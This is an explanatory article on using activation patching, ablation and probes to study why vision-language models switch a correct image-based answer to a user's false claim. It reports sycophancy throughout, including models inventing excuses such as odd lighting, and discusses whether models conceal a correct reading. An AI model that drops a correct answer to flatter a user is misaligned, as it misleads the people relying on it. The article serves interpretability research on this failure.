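# Activation patching and steering to restore image-consistent answers after false user claims

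## What happens when a model accepts a false claim about an image?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can answer questions about a photograph. Many of these models answer correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user makes a false claim about the image. This is usually called sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user against the evidence. To find out what goes wrong inside the model, researchers alter its internal activations (the numbers it computes to reach an answer) while it is producing the wrong answer, and check whether the right one comes back.

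A user sends a model a photograph of a red car and asks what colour the car is. The model answers "red". In a fresh conversation, the user sends the same photograph and question but adds that the car is blue, and the model answers "blue". The added statement is a false claim, meaning a statement in the prompt that the image contradicts. "Red" is the image-consistent answer and "blue" is the claimed answer. The model's run on the photograph and question alone is the neutral run, and its run with the claim added is the misled run. Most experiments on this problem compare the two runs.

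### How the picture reaches the answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose simple layout is a good guide to similar models. An image encoder, which is a separate network, turns patches of the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A small projector then converts each one into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the result as a sequence of "visual words" that comes before the question and that the language model handles like any other context. The positions in this sequence are called image tokens.

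*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists LLaVA-1.5's components as a 24-layer encoder, a two-layer projector and a 32-layer language model with about 7 billion parameters. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The model accepts the false claim about the car even though the claim adds only about five text tokens, roughly a hundredth of the number of image tokens.

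Inside the language model, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result:

x(next layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions through attention heads, each of which copies something from some positions to others. The colour of the car starts out at the image tokens and the model writes its answer from the last position, so attention heads have to carry "red" to that position. They also carry "blue" there from the user's sentence. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can work out what each head contributed. *Counting Circuits* (2026) bases its head-level analysis on this.

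After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every word it could write next. The logit difference to track is the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". In an invented example, the neutral run gives "red" 18 and "blue" 12, so the difference is 6 and "red" is about e⁶, or 400, times as likely as "blue". If the misled run gives 14 and 15, the difference is −1 and the model answers "blue". "Red" is still a close second, but the answer alone doesn't show this.

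Researchers can also look inside the model with a linear probe. They record the activations at some layer for many pictures of cars, train a simple classifier to predict each car's colour from them, and test it on new pictures. If the probe still predicts "red" during the misled run, the colour information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. The probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information for its answer, so researchers need an intervention to find out.

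### Four conflicts under one name

The literature on "conflict between image and text" mixes at least four situations.

A user may state a false opinion about an image, such as "I think the car is blue." If the model agrees with the user, that is sycophancy in the ordinary sense, and the 2024 benchmark MM-SY measures it.

A question may also take the falsehood for granted, as in "How many doors does the blue car have?" The user doesn't assert the falsehood, so the model has to detect it unprompted. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes this task from answering a plain question about whether an object exists. *MMOOC* (2026) further divides such questions by whether the object itself is missing ("What is the dog holding?" when there is no dog) or only a property of it ("What colour is the man's hat?" when he wears none). The question about the blue car is of the second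 kind.

The false claim can also come from supplied text, such as a caption that reads "a blue car in a driveway", and the user may have no view of their own. The stakes are higher in medicine. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) studies models that receive a chest X-ray together with a retrieved report that describes some other condition.

Unlike these three, a conflict with a memorised prior, meaning what the model learned in training about how things usually are, doesn't involve a false claim. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses a blue banana, which a model may call yellow although nobody has said it is. The red car can't illustrate this conflict because cars come in many colours.

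Errors on odd images and errors caused by false premises should be treated separately, because models don't fail in the same way on both. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on odd images with a neutral question, on ordinary images with a false premise in the prompt, and on odd images with a false premise that matched the memorised prior. With free-form answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 68% right on the odd images but only 40% on the ordinary images with a false premise. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 69% and 78%. The Qwen model also did better under both pressures combined (59%) than under the false premise alone, which would be unexpected if the two effects simply added up. These results call for some caution, because the free-form items with a false premise ask the model to explain the scene under that premise, so a model that complies is partly following instructions.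 Still, showing that an intervention works on images of blue bananas doesn't show that it works when a user insists that a red car is blue.

### How often models give way

The standard reference on supplied text is *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They paired the images in 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages with text, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. For the photographs, documents and figures, GPT-4o wrote one description supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. On everyday photographs, the false description cut the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 79% to 29% and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 86% to 51%. GPT-4o lost eight percentage points and Claude Sonnet lost none.

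They also computed a text preference ratio, which is the share of answers that follow the text out of all those that follow either the text or the image, in cases where the model's image-only and text-only answers differ. Under false descriptions, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 10% for Claude Sonnet. A larger language model lowered it somewhat, to 68% for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image and not on the text lowered its ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%.

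Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, gave six large models 499 unusual images with false text beside them, and GPT-5.1 scored 7.9%. However, the false text agreed with the memorised prior, so the test combined two of the four conflicts, and GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% even without text. The wording of the text also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.1 scored 68% on a subset of 100 images for which GPT-4o, rather than Gemini, wrote the false text. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models on video, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by 46 points when users denied its correct answers.

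False claims presupposed in a question mislead models about as well as open assertions do. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired an object in each of 258 photographs with a lookalike that was absent, such as a newspaper with a magazine. It tested ten models, five of them both with and without reasoning. On average, the models confirmed the object that was present 97% of the time and correctly denied the absent one 78% of the time. When the question assumed the absent object was there and asked where it was, they answered correctly only 44% of the time. So the same model can deny that there is a magazine and then, when asked where the magazine is, give a location. In the five models tested both ways, reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions from 61% to 40%.

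Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) examine that reasoning in the most detail in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They gave 462 questions from four datasets (clock faces, pathology images, competition mathematics with figures, and photographs that invite stereotypes) to five models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They kept only the questions that a model got right without pressure. Then they added the same wrong answer in five wordings: a flat statement (for the car, "The answer is blue."), a belief, a strong conviction, a claim of expertise, and a report that everyone else agrees. The pressure came either with the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed to the user's wrong one.

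| Model | Statement | Belief | Conviction | Expertise | Consensus | Mean | Mean, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79 | 30 | 18 | 51 | 39 | 43 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | 14 | 52 | 38 | 40 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 44 | 53 | 65 | 69 | 60 | 54 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53 | 29 | 25 | 39 | 39 | 37 | 11 |

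Surprisingly, the plainest wording was the most misleading, and an emphatic "I am absolutely convinced" was the least misleading in four of the five models. This may be because a flat statement right after the question looks like part of the task, while a stated conviction is clearly an opinion. Across paraphrases, the flat statement was still the most misleading on average, though a claim of expertise was more misleading in one of the four versions.

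A panel of language models judged whether the reasoning itself had gone wrong, and it agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The panel looked for four signs. The model may misdescribe the image to fit the user's claim, for instance by calling the red paint bluish. It may revise its reading because of the user's statement instead of checking that statement against the image. It may correctly conclude "red" and then switch to "blue" without citing anything new in the image. Or it may acknowledge "red" but invent an excuse for answering "blue", such as odd lighting.

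The models' reasoning and answers almost always went wrong together. At most 0.5% of responses to single-turn pressure combined sound reasoning with the user's wrong answer. So if these models still hold a correct reading of the image internally after accepting a false claim, it rarely appears in what they write.

Islam and colleagues also ran a text-based version of the activation interventions. They took questions on which a model had accepted the user's false claim under all five wordings, replaced the corrupted reasoning with the model's own reasoning from the unpressured run, left the claim in place and asked only for the final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on the mathematics questions, but only 31.4% on the pathology images. The restored text contains the derivation, so a model can follow it to the right answer without going back to the figure. The 79.2%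 is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but weak evidence about how the model interpreted the image.

### Three explanations for "blue"

The model may never have perceived the image well enough to answer reliably, which seems far-fetched for the colour of a red car but plausible for a pathology slide. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the five models answered between 79 and 99 of the 150 yes-or-no pathology questions correctly before any pressure, while guessing would yield about 75. Many of the correct answers they later abandoned were therefore probably lucky guesses. The models also gave way most on these questions. A correct answer to a neutral prompt is thus weaker evidence of good perception than it seems.

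Another possibility, the suppression reading, is that the model read the colour and still represents it during the misled run, but something keeps it from saying so. This fits a common account of sycophancy, in which training on human approval teaches a model to agree with people even when it has the right answer. There is some evidence that models retain visual information when they answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deep layers of vision-language models attend to the relevant region of the image even when the answer is wrong, though a model could attend to the car without registering that it is red. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* offers more direct evidence. It found that internal states encoded "blue" for the blue banana almost as strongly when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered correctly. However, the image in that case conflicted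 with a memorised prior, not with a user's claim.

The remaining possibility is that the model read the colour as evidence of limited strength, and the claim outweighed it. Nothing is being held back on this account. "Red" and "blue" both have support, and "blue" has more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, built a test for this from simple scenes whose colours they could make harder to see and texts they could make harder to decode. They measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy H of its answer (low when one word has nearly all the probability, high when several compete), once with the text alone and once with the image alone, and combined the two:

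ΔH = 2 (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

A text-only entropy of 0.2 and an image-only entropy of 0.6 give a ΔH of −1, so the text is the easier source. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in the ΔH at which they were equally likely to follow either source. The Qwen models followed the image even when the text was somewhat easier, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

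A text-only experiment on much stronger models supports the same conclusion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) attached false claims to exam questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a credible outside source more often than the user. It made little difference whether the user would see the answer, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it was also far less likely to adopt the same suggestion from a trustworthy source (27% against 98%). These results suggest that much of sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. It is unclear whether this carries over to images, since the exam questions had no picture for the models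 to look at again.

Suppression and outweighing are hard to tell apart. Both leave "red" readable inside the misled run, so finding it with a probe supports either explanation. Restoring the answer doesn't automatically decide between them either, because strengthening "red" enough would bring it back in both cases. Eldagla and colleagues describe the choice as one between concealed knowledge and unresolved uncertainty, which they say call for different remedies. Forcing a model to disclose what it knows helps only if it is concealing something.

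### Why the experiments use small open models

None of this work can be done through a chat window. Altering the residual stream at layer 15 requires the model's weights (its learned parameters) and code to run them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models cannot be used to study internal mechanisms because they return only text. Even a closed product's behaviour is hard to attribute to the underlying model, since hidden instructions and filters may also affect it.

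Researchers who need open weights could still use large models, but these cost more to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics processor. A model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte spread over many machines, according to *NNsight and NDIF* by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), who built a shared service to ease this problem. Of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 on, 60.6% used small models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge exam. The experiments on false claims about images mostly use models with 3 to 10 billion parameters for the same reasons.

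These models also give way most easily. *Words or Vision* found a stronger bias towards text in open models than in the best proprietary ones. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) had users dispute a model's moral judgement of an image without offering new evidence. Open models showed average sycophancy rates of 33.5 to 42.9%, compared with 7.3 to 16.4% for proprietary ones. A mechanism found in a 7-billion-parameter model may well exist in the larger systems people use every day, but the failure rates differ so much that researchers would need to check.

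## How is an activation from a neutral prompt patched into a misled run?

With a model's weights and code, a researcher can pause a run at any layer, overwrite some of the activations and let the model continue. In activation patching, the new values come from another run of the same model. In the red car example, the researcher copies some activations from the neutral run into the misled run and checks whether the answer returns to "red".

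The method comes from work on text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the first run into the second makes the model say "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation probably matters for the answer.

### The procedure

The car example takes three runs, all on the same photograph.

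1. Neutral run: the model gets the photograph and "What colour is the car?" The researcher saves its activations and its scores for "red" and "blue".
2. Misled run: the model gets the photograph and "The car is blue. What colour is the car?" The researcher saves the two scores.
3. Patched run: the model repeats the misled run, but at one chosen place, such as the last token after layer 15, the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the neutral run. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered value.

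The researcher repeats the third run for every place of interest, and all three runs for many photographs. The model's weights never change.

To measure the effect, take the logit difference (LD), here "red" minus "blue", in each run. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, define two measures for patching between two prompts about the same image. Their conflict is between the image and a memorised prior, but the formulas carry over:

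restoration score = (LD patched − LD misled) / (LD neutral − LD misled)

flip rate = examples in which the patch changes the top answer / all examples

A restoration score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the runs. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards "blue". The table shows invented numbers for three patches.

| Run | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" | LD | Restoration score | Answer |
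|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17 | 13 | +4 | 1 | red |
| Misled | 13 | 15 | −2 | 0 | blue |
| Patch A | 15 | 14 | +1 | 0.5 | red |
| Patch B | 14 | 14.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | blue |
| Patch C | 9 | 8 | +1 | 0.5 | green |

Patch A closes 3 points of the 6-point gap between the runs, so it scores 0.5, and "red" overtakes "blue". Patch B closes 1.5 points, which isn't enough to change the answer, and scores 0.25. If these were the results of one patch on two photographs, its mean restoration score would be 0.375 and its flip rate 50%.

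Patch C also scores 0.5, but it has only damaged the model. Both scores have fallen sharply, and "green" now has the highest score, at 10. The misled run starts with a high score for the wrong answer, so almost any damage lowers that score and improves the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this problem in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the two scores separately. The flip rate also misses the problem because it counts any change of answer, so it helps to count how often the new answer is the image-consistent one.

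Despite this flaw, both guides prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Suppose "red" and "blue" are the only candidates, and the misled run gives "red" a probability of 12%. Raising the logit difference by 1.5 three times takes that probability to 38%, then 73%, then 92%. These equal increases add 26, 35 and 19 percentage points, so a component can look more or less important depending on where the model started. Probability also hides harmful components when it is already near zero, since it can't fall much further.

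The restoration score is unreliable when the claim barely changed the model's output, because the denominator is then close to zero and the score can take almost any value. Lietzow and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the examples in which each of the two prompts produced its expected answer.

### Which activation to replace

The residual stream at one position holds everything the earlier layers have written there, so replacing it is a coarse intervention. Replacing the output of a single attention head or feed-forward block changes only what that head copied in or that block added. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream to find the right region and then moving to smaller parts.

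Patching smaller parts of the model takes more runs. Each of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers has 32 heads, so testing each head takes 1,024 patched runs per example. Testing the residual stream at every layer and each of about 600 positions takes around 19,000. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of sycophancy in text, patched individual heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but found this intractable on the hardware used for models of 32 billion or more.

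Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once, which gives clearer results but makes them harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Patching the layers together usually gave a peak effect at least 20% higher, possibly because it also stops corrupted information from flowing between them. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first.

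The choice of position matters just as much. Lietzow and colleagues patch only the last token, so they limit their conclusions to the late stage of the decision. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* patches the whole sequence because image information is spread over hundreds of tokens.

Replacing the whole sequence, however, can't show where the false claim affected the model. Everything after layer 15 depends only on the residual stream that leaves layer 15. If a researcher replaces that stream at every position, the remaining layers repeat the neutral run, so the restoration score for the first word of the answer is 1. The same happens at any other layer.

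Longer answers are a partial exception. When the model generates its second word, it can still attend to the claim's tokens in the layers below the patch, where they are unchanged. This may explain why, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), patching a text-only model from a clean prompt prevented sycophancy 86% of the time, but only 65% of the time when the patch covered a single layer.

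### Which way to patch

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the misled run into the neutral one to see whether "red" turns into "blue". Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from neutral to misled "denoising" and the reverse "noising", and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

Suppose two heads each copy "blue" from the user's sentence to the last position, and either one is enough to change the answer. Patching a neutral activation into one of them leaves the answer as "blue" because the other head still copies the word. A researcher who only patches in this direction would conclude that neither head matters. Patching from the misled run into the neutral run reveals both heads, because each one changes the answer to "blue" on its own.

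Now suppose the model answers "blue" only if both heads supply it. Patching either head with its neutral activation restores "red", while patching one misled activation into the neutral run leaves the answer at "red". Since nobody knows in advance how the heads are connected, it makes sense to test both directions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does this for sycophancy in text, and Lietzow and colleagues do it for images.

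### What the two runs should differ in

A patch can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two runs. The neutral and misled prompts in the car example differ in more than the word "blue". Only the misled prompt contains an assertion, and the prompts differ in length. Patching would therefore also reveal a head that reacts to any statement by the user, even if it has nothing to do with colour.

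One remedy is to give the neutral prompt a harmless sentence of the same length, such as "The car is old." "The car is red" is a worse choice, even though it differs from the false claim by only one word, because it puts the right answer in the text. A successful patch may then be carrying "red" from the sentence rather than from the photograph.

Equal length also gives each patched position a match in the other run. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, only swap in answer words that take up the same number of tokens. Where lengths differ, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* adds padding on the left so that the prompts end together. With an image at the start, this padding would misalign the image tokens, so it is safer to match positions by role, pairing image tokens with image tokens and question words with question words. The claim's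 tokens then have no match and stay unpatched. Later layers can read the claim from them again, which may weaken a patch that would otherwise have worked.

The alternative is to leave the prompt alone and spoil the image. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, use this design to study why models report objects that aren't there. They ran five models on 1,000 questions each about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes. After a normal run, they added random noise to all the image tokens at the input to the language model. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the tokens themselves and drove accuracy down to about chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time from the normal run and calculated its indirect effect:

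indirect effect = LD with the block restored − LD with the noised image

Dividing this by the full gap between the normal and noised runs gives a restoration score. In each model, 26 to 48 blocks had clearly different effects on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Liu, Zhong and colleagues use the term "visual grounding pathway" for the blocks that helped more on the questions the model got right.

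On the questions a model got wrong, restoring these grounding blocks tended to push it towards the wrong answer. The share of positive effects was 61–83% on correctly answered questions but 21–33% on the others. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the grounding representations have come to follow the model's non-visual expectations, but much of this has a simpler explanation. Patching pulls a run towards whatever the source run answered, and on these questions the source run was wrong, even though it is usually called "clean", which only means that nobody has tampered with it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues had also chosen these blocks because their effects were more favourable on the correctly answered questions.

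The same experiment shows why the restoration scores of individual blocks can't simply be summed. Restoring all the blocks of a pathway together had, on average, only about a third of the effect predicted by adding up their individual effects. The blocks carry overlapping information, so their individual scores count the same improvement more than once.

A more basic problem with noise is that the model was never trained on anything like it. Zhang and Nanda tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Certain heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped names to corrupt the prompt, the heads kept working and attended to the other name. With noise, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring some earlier heads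 that influence these heads recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found something similar with images. When they replaced a photograph of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass, they identified feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. When they used noise instead, they identified only the last layer. There is no known correct answer to check these results against, but the result from swapping photographs agrees better with earlier findings in language models. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, instead paint the object out of the photograph and keep only pairs in which the model recognises the object before the edit but not after.

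These image contrasts help find the components that carry visual information, but none of them includes a false claim, so they can't show what a false claim does to that information. For the red car, the prompt has to change instead of the image.

### Sufficient or necessary

If the model answers "red" again after a neutral activation is patched in, that activation was sufficient to restore the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, notes that this shows sufficiency only in the context of the run that received the activation. The rest of the misled run also contributes to the result, and a different activation might have worked just as well.

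Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher switches off the component in the misled run, usually by setting its output to zero. If the model stops saying "blue", it needed that component to say "blue". Schaumlöffel and colleagues combined patching with ablation by ranking attention heads by how much each one restored when patched, then switching them off in that order. The model's ability to locate objects fell much faster than when they switched off low-ranked heads, which suggests that the top heads were necessary as well.

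An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which can take over when another head is ablated. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, which made the ablated head look less important than it was. Setting a head's output to zero is also arbitrary, because the head may never produce that value in normal use. Some researchers substitute the head's average output, which is less likely to disrupt later layers.

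A successful ablation is better evidence for the suppression reading than a successful patch, because a patch copies activations from the neutral run that may already encode "red", while ablation adds nothing from that run. If switching off a head in the misled run reliably restores the right colour across many photographs, the misled run must still have had access to that colour.

### Why a later claim can't change the image tokens

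Most language models use causal attention, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order of a prompt as system instructions, then image, then the user's text. In a model with causal attention and a prompt in this order, a false claim about the car in the user's text cannot change the activations at the image tokens.

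The residual stream at position i after layer l is x(i, l). Under causal attention, x(i, l+1) depends only on x(1, l) through x(i, l). Before the first layer, every position up to the end of the image is the same in both runs, because the system instructions and the photograph are the same and the image encoder doesn't read the user's text. Each layer computes these positions only from their own values at the previous layer, so they remain the same in both runs after every layer.

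The image tokens in the misled run are therefore identical to those in the neutral run, so copying them across changes nothing and the restoration score is exactly 0. This is a useful test of the code, because any other score points to a bug or to a model with a different kind of attention. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* when they treat the image's stored keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, as a purely visual representation.

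The claim comes after the image, so it can only change activations at its own tokens, the question and the last token. If the user makes the claim in a second turn, it also comes after the model's first answer, so all activations up to and including the original "red" stay the same.

This rules out one version of the idea that a false claim distorts perception, because "The car is blue" can't change how the image tokens represent the car. But it also weakens an argument for suppression. A linear probe that decodes "red" from the image tokens of the neutral run must decode "red" from those of the misled run, because its input is the same, even if the colour never reaches the last token. Researchers have to look at later positions to learn anything about the misled run.

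### Where this argument fails

The argument fails if text comes before the image, because a caption above a photograph or a claim typed before the upload can affect every image token that follows. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) show such effects in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They put a question before a picture of coloured shapes and trained probes to tell from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers but worked well in the middle and late ones. Without a question, they stayed at chance in every layer.

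Song and colleagues then extracted the direction in the activations that marked a shape as relevant, and added it to other shapes. This could make a model include a blue cross when asked to count the green shapes. Success rates ranged from 60% for counting to nearly 100% for other questions. An instruction to focus on colour also strengthened the colour information in the image tokens. Image tokens are therefore worth patching when the claim comes before the image. However, the experiments tested which parts of the picture the text made relevant, so they don't show that a false caption can turn "red" into "blue" in the image tokens.

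The other exception is a model whose image tokens can attend to the text that follows them. In PaliGemma, described in *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024), the image and prompt tokens all attend to each other, and only the answer uses causal attention. This design was meant to let the image tokens take the task into account, but it also means that a false claim in the prompt can change them from the first layer on. Lietzow and colleagues found that the important heads in PaliGemma kept attending to the image under both of their prompts, whereas those in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT shifted between image and text. Changes in PaliGemma's image tokens between prompts could explain this difference, but Lietzow and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

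Even for PaliGemma, whether the image tokens can see the text depends on how the researcher feeds it in. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a robotics study, puts the instruction in the causal part that normally holds the answer, so the image tokens can't see it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions but not to a question that follows, so the argument still holds. The argument fails for the related T5Gemma 2, whose encoder processes image and prompt together, and for the design in *Seeing is Understanding* (2025), which deliberately lets image tokens attend to the user's question.

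### When a patch only delivers the answer

In models where the argument holds, a patch from the neutral run must be applied at a token after the image. The last token is the obvious choice, but a patch there is also the most likely to succeed for an uninteresting reason.

After the final layer, the word scores depend only on the last token's residual stream, so replacing it with the neutral one gives a restoration score of 1 by definition. Patching one or two layers earlier will often give a similar result, because the neutral run's activation already mostly encodes the answer "red". In both cases the patch copies an answer from the neutral run into the misled run, which would work even if the misled run contained no information about the car's colour.

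Patching a later component can restore an answer even if an earlier component it depends on stays broken. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head passes "Nobel" along, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron brings "Prize" back without repairing the head, because the neuron's saved output already reflects the information the head passed along.

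Using a different photograph for the neutral run helps to show whether the patch carries a specific answer or something more general, such as a tendency to rely on the image. Suppose the researcher patches the activation from a neutral run on a green car into the misled run on the red one. If the model outputs "green", the patch carried an answer. If it outputs "red", the patch more likely carried something general, and the colour came from the misled run.

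Patching single heads can also help if the researcher checks what each head writes. Lietzow and colleagues converted the change in each head's output between their two prompts into word scores. A few late heads had the colour shown in the image among their top 20 words in more than 80% of examples, so these heads write the answer directly. Most of the other important heads almost never had the colour in their top 20, and they seem to control which information reaches the later heads. If patching one of these other heads restores "red", the patch is less likely to have simply inserted the answer.

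## Do patches from a neutral prompt bring the correct answer back?

Patches from a neutral prompt sometimes restore the correct answer. In vision-language models, researchers have reversed between about a quarter and three quarters of the wrong answers they targeted, but few of these experiments rule out the possibility that the patch just carried the answer over from the neutral run. Experiments that switch off or amplify parts of the misled run give more convincing results.

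### The precedent in text

*When Truth Is Overridden* tested sycophancy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The neutral prompt contained only the question. The misled prompt began with an opinion that always named a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven language models of similar size gave the user's answer in 47 to 95% of cases.

The researchers patched the layer at which the two prompts led to the most different predictions, which was layer 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5 7B. They found it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Copying the neutral activation into the misled run at this layer cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. Copying the misled activation into the neutral run raised sycophancy to 47%.

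The patch replaced the output of the last of Llama's 32 layers, which fixes the answer by definition. That would explain the apparent control in both directions, and the 47% result fits this explanation. When users stated an opinion and described their own expertise, Llama agreed with them 46 to 49% of the time, and the expertise made almost no difference. A patch that only carried the misled run's answers into the neutral run should therefore produce about 47%.

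The layer-by-layer curves are more informative. In Llama, the two runs began to favour different answers around layers 16 to 19, and in the misled run the correct answer never built up a strong lead. The lens should have shown such a lead if the model had first reached the right answer and then replaced it to agree with the user. But the lens only detects information already in the form of an answer, so the model could still encode the relevant information in another form.

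Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a way to distinguish whether a patch removes the effect of the user's claim or carries over the answer. They added a third prompt in which the user states no opinion but the letters of two options are swapped, so that the correct answer moves from D to B, for example. If a patch from the neutral run changes the model's answer from B back to D, it must have carried over the answer, because this prompt contains no claim to remove.

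In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last token had almost no effect on the relabelled run until layer 17, where the effect jumped. In the misled run, patches started to work around layer 12. Between these layers, the model has not yet retrieved an answer, and a patch removes an effect of the user's opinion on the last token. From layer 17 on, a patch transfers the answer itself, whether or not the user has claimed anything.

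The same comparison showed two groups of attention heads. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered in the misled run also mattered in the relabelled run (correlation 0.85), and they carried whichever answer the model was about to give. In earlier layers, a few heads mattered only in the misled run. Linear probes could decode the user's wrong answer from these "opinion heads" but were much worse at decoding the correct one. Switching off a small set of them removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely lowered its accuracy on neutral prompts. In a Mistral and a Gemma model, the user's opinion was spread over more heads.

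Chen and colleagues kept only questions that a model still answered correctly after every swap of letters or contents between the correct option and a wrong one, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Since they ablated these heads and patched nothing in, the misled run must still have contained the information needed for the correct answer. This doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer and then suppressed it. The user's opinion comes before the model looks up an answer and steers the lookup towards the wrong option.

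The mechanism also depends on what the user says. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without using its words. But when the user only objected ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the heads specific to this pushback encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. This is the closest result to literal suppression, but the model had already written its correct answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads could simply read it there. A false claim such as "The car is blue" names an alternative, so the mechanism for stated opinions is probably more relevant to it.

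### Patching LLaVA's wrong agreements

Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, applied patching to false statements about images. The test, MATS, gives a model an image and a statement and asks whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE. Some statements are plainly false, such as one that says a couch is above a teddy bear. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of these.

In each of 420 patching trials, Thube paired two LLaVA runs on the same image, one in which the model had correctly rejected a false statement and one in which it had accepted one. Thube then copied activations, such as the output of an attention head or a feed-forward block, from the first run into the second. The patch changed the answer from TRUE to FALSE in about 23% of trials. Patching attention worked better than patching feed-forward blocks, and only a handful of heads in the best layers had much effect.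 The 23% is an average over patches in different places, so it isn't the share of wrong answers that the best patch would correct.

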